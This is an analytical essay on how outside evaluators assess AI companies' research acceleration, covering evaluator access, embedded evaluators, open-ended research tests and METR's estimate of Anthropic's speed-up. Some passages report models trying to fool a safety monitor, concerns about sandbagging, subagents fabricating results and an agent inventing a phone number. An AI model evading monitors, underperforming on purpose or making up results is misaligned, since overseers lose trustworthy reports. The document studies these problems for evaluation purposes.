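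METR assumed these statements were true and did not verify them. An outsider would have struggled to check most of them with API access alone. The statements still have some value, because a company takes a greater risk by making a specific false statement than by saying nothing. But OpenAI can vouch only for what it knows, and a company that hasn't looked very hard for a better way to use a model may sincerely report that it has found none.

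The projection seems to have held for OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol had a time horizon of about 11 hours in June 2026 under METR's usual scoring rule. Anthropic's Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours by then, but the projection did not cover Anthropic. METR had also switched to a larger set of tasks, which raised its estimate of GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Raising the worst-case estimate by the same proportion gives about 21 hours, which Mythos Preview did not clearly exceed. But METR can't measure reliably above 16 hours with those tasks, so it could not have told whether a model had passed 20 hours.

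The argument also covers only a very large acceleration. An agent that doubled the pace of research would be far below METR's tenfold limit but could meet Anthropic's threshold. By the time METR tested Opus 5.5, whether an agent could do this had become the more pressing question, and comparing time horizons does little to answer it.

### Reviewing the developer's own evidence

Evaluators can save time by examining a developer's evidence instead of collecting all of it themselves. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the automated R&D section of Anthropic's February risk report, which covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. METR later updated the review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make, and promised another update if the final text affected its opinion. Such a review gives outsiders some influence over the developer's argument, unlike a list of test scores.

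An outside review of a developer's internal data can use evidence that no short test could produce, such as how much the developer's engineers benefit from a model. But the developer decides which data to collect and, unless the evaluator has broad access, which to show.

Longer access to internal data can change an evaluator's mind. In an eleven-week study at Anthropic that ended in October 2026, METR estimated that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast as before. Its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to thezvi's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which also compares the result with the system card for Opus 5.5. Six weeks earlier, the system card had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. That figure lies within METR's uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3, so the longer study did not refute it.

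### Reasoning, refusals and fine-tuning

The kind of access evaluators get matters as much as how long they have it. OpenAI gave METR GPT-5.6 Sol's raw written reasoning, which customers do not normally see. Reading this reasoning helps evaluators find cheating and deliberate underperformance. In experiments described in METR's *Progress Report* (2025), models worked on a difficult science problem while trying to convince an automated monitor that they were working in a different field. Monitors that could read the reasoning were highly effective, mainly because the models nearly always wrote down how they planned to evade the monitor.

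This works only if training hasn't taught the model to disguise its reasoning. METR found that a small model trained against a much larger monitor could learn to fool it. OpenAI's assurance about training pressure is therefore important to the whole assessment.

OpenAI also provided a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol, apparently one without the usual restrictions. A model that refuses a task gets the same score as one that can't do it, so refusals can make a model look less capable than it is. Refusals are a bigger problem in biology and hacking, but an AI R&D task may also trigger one if it involves attacking an image classifier, for example.

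METR's list of what OpenAI provided does not include fine-tuning, so METR could not train GPT-5.6 Sol to perform better on its tests. Hubinger considered supervised fine-tuning the most reliable way to measure a model's ability.

Some evaluators also want to change when models are evaluated. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, wrote on X that the release date is no longer the important barrier, because a capable misaligned model could already cause harm during training or internal tests. The release date is no longer the important barrier for AI R&D either, because a company can use a model to develop its successor months before customers have access to it.

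### Who can publish what

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post. METR had an informal understanding that the teams would check only for confidential information, and says it did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". For Opus 5.5, METR drafted its summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text.

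A right to block publication doesn't in itself make a favourable report less reliable, because an honest evaluator would have reached the same conclusion without it. It mainly affects what people can infer when no report appears, since the evaluator may have found nothing, found something alarming or never had access.

An evaluator's dependence on the company's goodwill may be more damaging. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because this access is voluntary, "you have to stay on their good side". An evaluator worried about losing access may test less aggressively or soften its warnings, which would lower the detection rate without anyone noticing.

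Proposed standards address some of this. METR employees contributed to AEF-1, a standard for the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations, and to STREAM, which specifies what companies should disclose to show that their tests were rigorous. In late 2025, STREAM covered only chemical and biological weapons, not AI R&D. METR has since published its own proposals for assessing alignment, companies' control over their agents, and the acceleration of AI R&D.

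### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same with "employee-like access". By December, both companies had begun letting evaluators in, on very different terms.

On October 15, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had begun working inside the company. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that they have desks, company laptops and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. It withholds customer data, legally privileged communications and, in general, details of model architecture. METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices without Anthropic's approval.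 Anthropic can demand cuts only in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR can say publicly if it considers the cuts excessive.

METR's employee-level access is the highest of three levels, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. Evaluators at the middle level get less information but can also publish without Anthropic's permission. Those at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's consent to publish.

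Anthropic has also brought in the consulting firm Accenture and pays for its work. The two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's own requirements for evaluators include financial independence, which seems hard to reconcile with this arrangement if that requirement applies to Accenture.

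OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on November 16. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms:

| Organisation | Subject | Length | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months, with a team of six | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
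| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not specified | Not specified |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | No public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Analysing the inside of models during training | Not specified | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some public findings |

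ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI's assessors can see some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems. That is much more than an API provides. But Apollo can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance, and it can't publish what they say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

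In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She argues that conversations with employees help evaluators find what they have missed. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. The programme may well grow, but so far it clearly falls short of what Altman promised.

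Anthropic's programme is closer to the promise, though it is small. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic compares the evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks, but Krell points out that banks get whole teams of examiners who follow long-established procedures. He expects the METR team to spend most of its time just keeping up with internal documents.

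Better access also doesn't guarantee that the public sees the evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most useful in its eleven-week study. The company said this information could help other developers move faster. Readers have to trust METR's judgement, but METR at least saw the evidence, which it could not have done in ten days with an API.

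For AI R&D, the scope of these programmes matters more than how many documents the evaluators can read. METR's team at Anthropic can examine the company's risks and practices in general, which should include how much its models contribute to research. OpenAI's first four assessments concern alignment and safeguards, and none is designed to measure how well its models do AI research or how much they speed it up.

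## Research that cannot be scored automatically

Even evaluators with full access to a company have to decide whether an agent's research is good. Most tests of AI R&D ability score that research automatically, which works only for some kinds of research.

### Well-specified tasks and open-ended research

A well-specified task has a fixed goal and a score that a computer can calculate. In the NanoGPT speedrun, for example, anyone can time two training scripts and see which is faster. In open-ended research, researchers also have to choose the question and judge the result. They decide which hypotheses are worth testing, what evidence would settle them, and when to abandon an approach.

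Many projects have a clear goal but no settled way to measure success. A team that wants to make a model more honest, for example, has to choose how to measure honesty, and a bad measure can make a useless method look good. Test designers usually avoid such projects. METR acknowledged, in a passage Witkin quotes, that automatic scoring tends to make tasks less open-ended and to reduce "the need for sensible value judgments".

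### Passing the tests and doing usable work

The main reason to suspect that scores overstate research ability is that AI companies train their models on the same kinds of tasks that evaluators use to test them. Reinforcement learning rewards are easiest to calculate when a program can check the result. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that any task precise enough to score is also precise enough to train on. Some software platforms, such as Harbor, are used for both testing and training. Keeping the test tasks secret only partly helps, because the training tasks may closely resemble them. An agent could therefore have had much practice at reducing a measured error but very little at deciding whether that error matters.

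Automatic tests also check only some of what makes work usable. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared automatic scoring with human review on 18 real programming tasks, which had taken people an average of 1.3 hours. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the projects' own tests in 38% of attempts. METR reviewed 15 of its solutions by hand, including four that had passed, and found none that the projects could have used without changes. The four that had passed each needed an estimated 26 more minutes of human work, about a third of the time people had taken for a whole task. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and one didn't do what the task required.

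METR (2026) repeated the comparison on a larger scale in March. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a software project accepts, reviewed 296 AI-written solutions to problems from SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark. Most had passed the benchmark's automatic tests. The solutions came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each one.

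The maintainers also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR corrected for this by dividing each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with a rate of 34% would get 50%. Even after this correction, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the models' solutions that passed the tests.

The much lower earlier result, none out of four, is hard to compare with the later one because four solutions are too few to establish a rate and the changes were far larger. The human versions averaged over 500 lines of code, compared with about 17 in the later study.

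The models may be capable of better work than either study measured. Each agent submitted its work once, whereas human programmers would normally revise their work after a review, and better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints about style. METR also found that benchmark scores were rising about 10 percentage points a year faster than approval rates, but calls the evidence for this weak. When METR counted only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank by more than half and was well within the margin of error.

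The gap between passing tests and doing usable work could be smaller for AI R&D, because a researcher may not care about the documentation of a script that will run only once. It could also be larger, because code that passes its tests while doing the wrong thing can ruin an experiment without anyone noticing.

### How one score can be both too high and too low

Suppose an agent passes the automatic tests on 60 of 100 tasks, and reviewers would accept half of those solutions. Working alone, the agent produces 30 usable results. But 15 of its 40 failures came from login pages and usage limits that a person could have dealt with in a minute, and it would have solved another 10 tasks with a larger budget. With that help, and a chance to revise its work after a review, it might produce 80 usable results. The 60% score is therefore twice the agent's rate of usable results when it works alone,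 but well below the 80% it might reach with help.

Kapoor and colleagues argue that both errors are common in benchmarks. To measure the best attainable result, they recommend "open-world evaluations". Evaluators give an agent one long, realistic task, help it past obstacles unrelated to the ability they are testing, and read the logs instead of relying on a single score.

In their first such evaluation, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 had to create a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. It built and submitted a breathing-exercise app within about 45 minutes, for $25. Apple approved the app ten days later, by which time the agent had spent about $975 checking for a decision. People stepped in five times, but only once because of a mistake by the agent, which had lost track of its login details.

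The logs also showed that the agent made up a phone number for Apple's form, which a pass-or-fail grade would have missed. Apple approved the finished app even though its sound switch did nothing, so even Apple's approval was a rough measure of quality.

A single success like this shows that something is possible but gives little evidence of how often it would happen. Results can also vary more between runs of the same agent than between models, so open-world evaluations are poorly suited to ranking models. They are more useful for safety assessments, where a developer needs to know what a model could do under favourable conditions.

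### Two unpublished papers

To evaluate open-ended AI research, researchers have submitted AI-written papers to conferences without telling the reviewers who wrote them. At least one system has had a paper accepted at a major conference, with some human help on the manuscript. But papers are inexpensive to produce, so a developer can submit many and report only the successes. If each paper had a 10% chance of acceptance, 20 submissions would produce at least one acceptance about 88% of the time. Conference reviewing is also inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

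*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) introduced an alternative called a shadow evaluation. An agent receives the central question of a finished but unpublished paper, so it cannot look up the findings. That paper's authors, who have worked on the question for months, then grade the agent's work as if they were reviewing for a top conference.

They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about whether changes to a language model's parameters can separate and control its personality traits. The other was about how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate because the data have changed.

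The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and a general-purpose scaffold called OpenClaw. Each had $3,000 in API credits, further credits for renting chips, full control of a computer with internet access, and five days. At the deadline, both had submitted drafts that their own automated reviewer rated below the standard for acceptance, so the researchers gave them a sixth day. These are the grades the authors gave the final papers:

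| Criterion | Personality traits | Changed data |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

The agents did much better at engineering than at research. They repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Of the 11 collaborators who predicted how this would go, nine expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The original authors were also impressed by the literature reviews, and said the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas.

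### What went wrong

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the research team's essay summarising the study, reports that the team spent over a hundred hours analysing the logs. That analysis covered only part of the material. *Transect* (2026), which introduces a tool for analysing such logs, examined one run from the project in which the agents generated 13 million tokens, 89% of them in work the main agent had delegated to other agents. Reading them all at 250 words a minute would take roughly 650 hours.

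Kirgis and colleagues identified five kinds of failure. The first was poor judgement about what counts as good evidence. The agents tested their ideas on small sets of artificial or hand-picked examples and drew sweeping conclusions. In the project on changed data, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap".

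The agents also gave up on ideas too early and rarely went back to them. The agent studying personality traits had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. The other agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours. It had more than 100 hours left, but it wrote a paper about its negative results instead of trying another approach.

Criticism from an automated reviewer did not lead the agents to better ideas. The reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding qualifications and narrowing their claims. The survey *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) treats finding a known error and being useful to an author as different abilities that need different evidence. The agents' reviewer seems to have been better at finding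 errors than at being useful, partly because it listed fatal flaws next to trivial ones.

The remaining failures were more mundane. Both agents left more than half of their API credits unspent, although they had instructions to use them and could check the balance at any time. They also lost track of explicit rules during the run. Both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, so the organisers would have rejected them without review.

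The team found no significant cheating. The agents began with exciting claims and dropped them when the experiments didn't support them. Agents working under a main agent made up or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught all five.

Kirgis and colleagues then repeated the project on changed data with GPT-5.6 Sol and Codex, OpenAI's scaffold. The limits on time and API spending were the same, but this scaffold restarted the agent whenever it stopped with resources left. GPT-5.6 Sol had the opposite budgeting problem and spent all $3,000 in just over two days. It spent most of the money trying out ideas, which left little for testing the best one properly or writing the paper. It found a real dataset that had changed over time, a clear improvement, but its experiments were again too small and it made no original contribution.

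### How much the rejections prove

Two rejections are a very small sample. At the usual 95% confidence level, an agent that fails both of two independent attempts could still have a true success rate of up to 78%. Most of the evidence is in the logs, where similar mistakes appeared with different questions, models and scaffolds.

The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Either could have made them harsher. It seems unlikely that this led them to judge good papers as bad, because their objections were specific and the automated reviewers raised many of the same ones. But the automated reviewers may reject everything, and nobody can tell from two bad papers whether they would have recognised a good one.

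The unspent credits could reflect weak elicitation. Kirgis and colleagues count them as a failure by the agents and doubt that more time would have helped, since the experts criticised the choice of experiments more than their number. The GPT-5.6 Sol run gives this some support, because forcing an agent to use its whole budget did not fix the research, but the agent spent the money too badly for the run to be a clean test. The budget was also modest. At the $150 an hour METR assumed for the speedrun, $3,000 pays for 20 hours of human work, and the original authors had spent months on their papers.

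The set-up had other problems. A bug in OpenClaw forced the agent studying changed data to restart 14 times and the other agent five times. Each restart erased some of the agent's working memory. Pilot runs without extended reasoning had produced much worse papers, so settings clearly mattered. The researchers couldn't use Anthropic's strongest model at the time because the company had deliberately limited that model's ability to do AI R&D. But an older model had published an iPhone app using OpenClaw, so the scaffold probably doesn't explain everything.

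The core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, and they acknowledge that this could have affected how they designed the study and read the logs. They included collaborators with other views, some of whom thought the agents were stuck on early conclusions, not short of creativity. This difference matters for forecasting because a better scaffold might force an agent to start afresh, while creativity could be harder to add.

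The study is good evidence that mid-2026 agents with ordinary scaffolds could not reliably turn an open question into a strong paper in a week. It is much weaker evidence about the best results anyone could have got from those agents, or about newer models. The researchers also don't know how much progress at the leading AI companies depends on this kind of research.

### Tests of research judgement

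A test that separates judgement from programming can include more tasks than a shadow evaluation. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had models design experiments while a separate agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code. Each of the eight tasks, such as selecting training data, had a limit of 40 hours on one H100 chip. The researchers also hired 24 experts, who worked with the same coding agent, and compared the models with the best expert's result on each task.

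The main measure is how much computing time a model saves compared with an expert. If the expert needs 40 hours of computing time to reach a given score and the model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37, and each run cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's.

Since December 2025, the leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months. Their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only about every 15 months, with no clear acceleration. Both trends can hold because scores rise slowly late in a long run. If every doubling of computing time adds five points, a model that is always five points ahead needs half the time to reach any given score. The multiplier's faster growth therefore doesn't mean that the models' results are becoming twice as good every three months.

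Opus 4.8 had a multiplier of 0.84, which is statistically indistinguishable from the best experts' level, yet the original authors rejected both of its papers. The standards differ, since a good result within 40 chip-hours is not a conference paper, but the contrast suggests that designing experiments towards a known target is a much smaller part of research than it might seem.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested part of this directly by hiding the scoring method on four tasks, so that models had to work out how to measure progress. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Claude Opus 4.5's fell by a similar proportion. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The experts did not attempt these harder versions and would probably have done worse too, so the test may exaggerate how far the models fell behind people.

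None of the 540 model submissions that the team classified contained a truly new component, and neither did any of the experts' submissions. The tasks apparently don't require invention, so this result can't show whether models are capable of it. The strongest experts did have a clear advantage in how they judged improvements. They first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, which makes it easier to mistake luck for progress.

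Good judgement also includes knowing which experiments are worth running. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five models could predict the effects of 269 proposed changes on results in eight old machine learning competitions. Opus 5.5 did best, correctly predicting whether a change would help or hurt in 82% of cases. Its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in outcomes (R² = 0.49).

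Under a simple statistical model, choosing the idea with the best prediction gives, on average, √0.49, or 70%, of the gain from the idea that is actually best. Choosing ideas this way could save a lot of computing time, but it cannot replace experiments. All five models underestimated large effects. When a change improved a score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically predicted an improvement of about 1.2. A company that relied on such predictions might therefore undervalue its most important ideas.

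Real research could be harder to predict. The researchers had asked for half of the changes to make results worse, but people normally propose only ideas they expect to help, and it may be more difficult to tell which of those will work. The competitions were also public, so the models may have read about what worked in them.

The main conclusion of *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is that models seem to have less trouble finding the directions a field is working on than turning them into concrete approaches. The researchers gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared the models' proposals with papers that people published in the same fields in 2026. The proposals reached about 26% of the human level in matching the work those papers cited, and 18% in matching the papers' own ideas.

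A proposal can be good without resembling anything people did, so a low match doesn't by itself show poor judgement. Zhong and colleagues therefore also asked experts to compare proposals with the 2026 papers, without telling them which came from an AI. The AI proposals trailed the papers most in how likely they seemed to succeed, and those with ideas that no human paper shared did worst. This makes it less likely that the models had found good directions that people had overlooked. However, experts can misjudge unfamiliar ideas, and rating an idea's chances is a weaker test than running the experiment.

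## From research ability to faster AI development

An AI system with poor research judgement can still speed up AI development if people supply the judgement. Someone with a good idea still has to write the code, run the experiment, find the bugs and interpret the results, and an agent may be good at most of that. If it turns a two-week job into a three-day one, the next model arrives sooner. The same agent might write a paper that every reviewer rejects if it worked alone on an open question, and a test of that kind would not measure how much it speeds up people's work.

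### Helping researchers without replacing them

Daniel Paleka makes this argument in *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration*. He thinks whole research projects are hard to automate because nobody knows how to train a model to have good ideas. It takes a long time to find out whether an idea was good, so a training algorithm would get few rewards to learn from. But he expects large gains from shortening researchers' feedback loops, meaning the time between having an idea and finding out whether it works. Companies could achieve this with existing training methods. His examples of useful tasks include:

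- turning instructions into code, and working out what the researcher meant when the instructions are vague;
- learning over time what a particular researcher wants;
- running experiments and fixing minor problems along the way;
- checking code for bugs and suspicious logic;
- finding anomalies in data;
- monitoring experiments and raising the alarm when something looks wrong.

These tasks take up much of a researcher's time, and examples of them are fairly easy to collect and grade. Companies can also record what their own researchers type and train models to imitate it. A company that wants faster research is therefore probably working on these tasks already. Paleka concludes that tests of autonomous research give a poor idea of how much research is speeding up.

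He is right about the final grade of a solo project, but "says nothing" goes too far. An agent needs many of the skills on his list to do a project alone. In the two shadow evaluations, for example, the agents repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments, although the original authors later rejected the agents' papers. An evaluator who reports how well an agent did each part of the work can learn something about its value as an assistant, even if the project fails.

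An agent that scores well when working alone on tasks with a fixed goal isn't necessarily a good assistant either. It might misunderstand what researchers ask for, or produce work that takes them hours to check.

### How bottlenecks limit the gain

The main objection is that faster coding does little for the parts of research that aren't coding. If AI makes a share f of the work s times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

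1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose a feedback loop takes ten days, of which four are spent on coding. The second column of this table shows what faster coding would achieve. The third shows the effect if AI could speed up eight of the ten days:

| Speed of the work AI helps with | AI helps with 40% of the loop | AI helps with 80% of the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times as fast | 1.25 | 1.67 |
| 10 times as fast | 1.56 | 3.57 |
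| Instant | 1.67 | 5 |

If AI already makes coding ten times faster, making it instant would barely speed up research, and helping with more kinds of work would speed it up much more. Coding scores could therefore keep rising at a company without its research getting much faster, while a modest improvement in monitoring experiments could make a visible difference.

The formula treats research as a sequence of steps, but researchers can start a second project while they wait for the first experiment to finish. The supply of chips then limits how much they can do. If a company's chips are already busy around the clock, agents that write code for ten times as many experiments won't allow it to run ten times as many, but they can help it waste fewer. If bugs currently ruin a fifth of all experiments, catching every bug in advance would yield 25% more useful results from the same chips (1/0.8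 = 1.25).

Extra experiments are also worth less than the ones researchers would have run anyway, because people usually try their most promising ideas first. Suppose the second-best idea is worth half as much as the best, the third-best a third as much, and so on. Testing twelve ideas instead of one would then produce only about three times as much value.

These limits reduce the effect of AI assistance, but they don't show that it is small. Its size depends on how researchers spend their time, how many chips they have and how quickly good ideas run out. No test of an agent measures any of these, so estimating the effect requires information from inside the company developing the AI.

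### METR's two reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating R&D. METR's May review agreed with this conclusion but did not find it adequately supported by the report. METR would probably have disagreed if the report had been its only evidence.

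One criticism of the report was that its argument missed the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate AI R&D before fully automating it. Evidence that a model can't replace researchers does not address this possibility.

METR also thought Anthropic's survey of how its staff used the model provided little evidence about the overall risk. It criticised the survey's sample size, framing and lack of detailed response options, and noted that people find such questions hard to answer accurately. Anthropic had also counted a missing response as a "no" when summarising the results.

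Surveys can miss a lot when they have small samples or coarse questions. If all 15 people surveyed say that a model could not replace a junior researcher, as many as 18% of their colleagues might still disagree, at the usual 95% confidence level. Respondents would also give the same "no" for a model that does 70% of a junior researcher's work as for one that does 5%.

According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including the survey, internal research tests and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

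METR accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release, including its own evaluations and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field. Customers had been using the model for about three months, so it seems likely that someone would have noticed such an ability, although a company that had automated a field might have kept quiet.

Anthropic still rated the risk from automated R&D as low in its second Risk Report in August 2026, but with less conviction, and its best task-based tests were saturated, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that the company said AI made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the pace had doubled.

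The private version was less reassuring. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) writes that Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report corresponded to a speed-up of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

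The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in any such estimate, and a reader of the public version could not have known that the company's estimate was so close to 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

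These two judgements are compatible. An early warning threshold is useful only if a company reaches it before the danger becomes severe, and research that moves twice as fast under close human direction is still far from running without that direction.

### METR's study at Anthropic

The best public evidence of how much AI speeds up a leading developer is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on the same day as the November review. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR employees worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

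As thezvi describes, the team interviewed about 15 key employees and saw internal data on:

- benchmark scores, including those of unreleased models;
- training compute and the efficiency of training methods;
- headcount, and which employees had contributed to which advances;
- the amount of code staff submitted and the company's spending on AI agents;
- research contributions that AI had made autonomously.

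Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive, and the interviews excluded some topics. The team worked from records and conversations and did not try the unreleased models itself.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

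### How the index works

The public evidence is mostly about AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The research group Epoch AI designed the original index to combine many benchmarks into one score. This avoids the problem that any single benchmark eventually becomes too easy.

Epoch's index gives every model a capability C and every benchmark a difficulty D. It assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark is

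1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

where s determines how quickly scores on that benchmark rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer searches for the values of C, D and s that best fit all the known scores. Models don't all have to take the same tests, as long as enough of the tests overlap to place everything on one scale.

METR compared how quickly Anthropic's benchmark scores rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it had in the previous two.

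The comparison relies on several unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* lists them under the codenames METR received. Model 2 finished training in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. Another unreleased model dates from 2022. METR placed unreleased models on the timeline at the date most Anthropic employees gained access.

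The acceleration looks smaller when the newest models are left out. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put it at 1.7, and Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes the newest models. Anyone who tracks only public releases may therefore notice an acceleration late, because the company is already using the models that provide the evidence internally.

### How much the estimate depends on the analysis

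The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. When METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

Nobody can directly measure the distance between two levels of difficulty. Suppose the index rises by 10 points in one year and 19 in the next, an acceleration by a factor of 1.9. If the hardest tasks are closer together in difficulty than the index implies, those 19 points might correspond to only 11 on a corrected scale, and the factor would be 1.1. If they are further apart, it would be higher than 1.9. METR's time horizon has a similar weakness, because equal steps along its scale may not represent equal progress.

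METR also obtained a much lower figure, 1.4, when it included models from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offered two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, in which case part of the apparent acceleration comes from later scores reflecting ability more accurately, and 1.9 is too high. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case their scores are a poor guide to Anthropic's progress. The public evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right.

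It is also hard to tell a lasting acceleration from a single jump. Suppose a company normally gains 10 points a year. If its rate doubles, it gains 20 points the next year. It also gains 20 if its rate stays the same but one lucky breakthrough adds 10 points. Evaluators can distinguish the two cases only by measuring later models. After another six months, the company will have gained 10 more points if its rate doubled, but only five if it had a single breakthrough.

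According to thezvi, someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress jumped with Claude Mythos but its rate didn't otherwise change. The newer unreleased models made a lasting change in the rate look more plausible to METR. But this evidence comes from three models that finished training within about four months of each other, so it can't show that the faster rate will last.

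The choice of baseline also matters, because Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly before late 2025, which would make any later rate look fast by comparison. The index also consists of tasks with checkable answers. In Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR acknowledges that the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks that are harder to define.

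The figure of 1.9 may also be too low for the near future. Growth over a whole year is an average, so it would understate the current pace if progress sped up during that year. Anthropic may automate more research tasks, which could speed up progress further.

The evidence makes some acceleration on checkable tasks very likely. Support for a factor of about two is much weaker, and there is little evidence on whether Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast at choosing research questions.

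### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, and that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, by October 2026. The 80% figure is a subjective guess, and Anthropic's employees didn't agree on the answer.

The interviews show why they might disagree. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to code, and that they test many more ideas now that AI helps. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. Both could be right, since new employees also use AI, and an accurate account would have to divide the credit for their work between hiring and AI.

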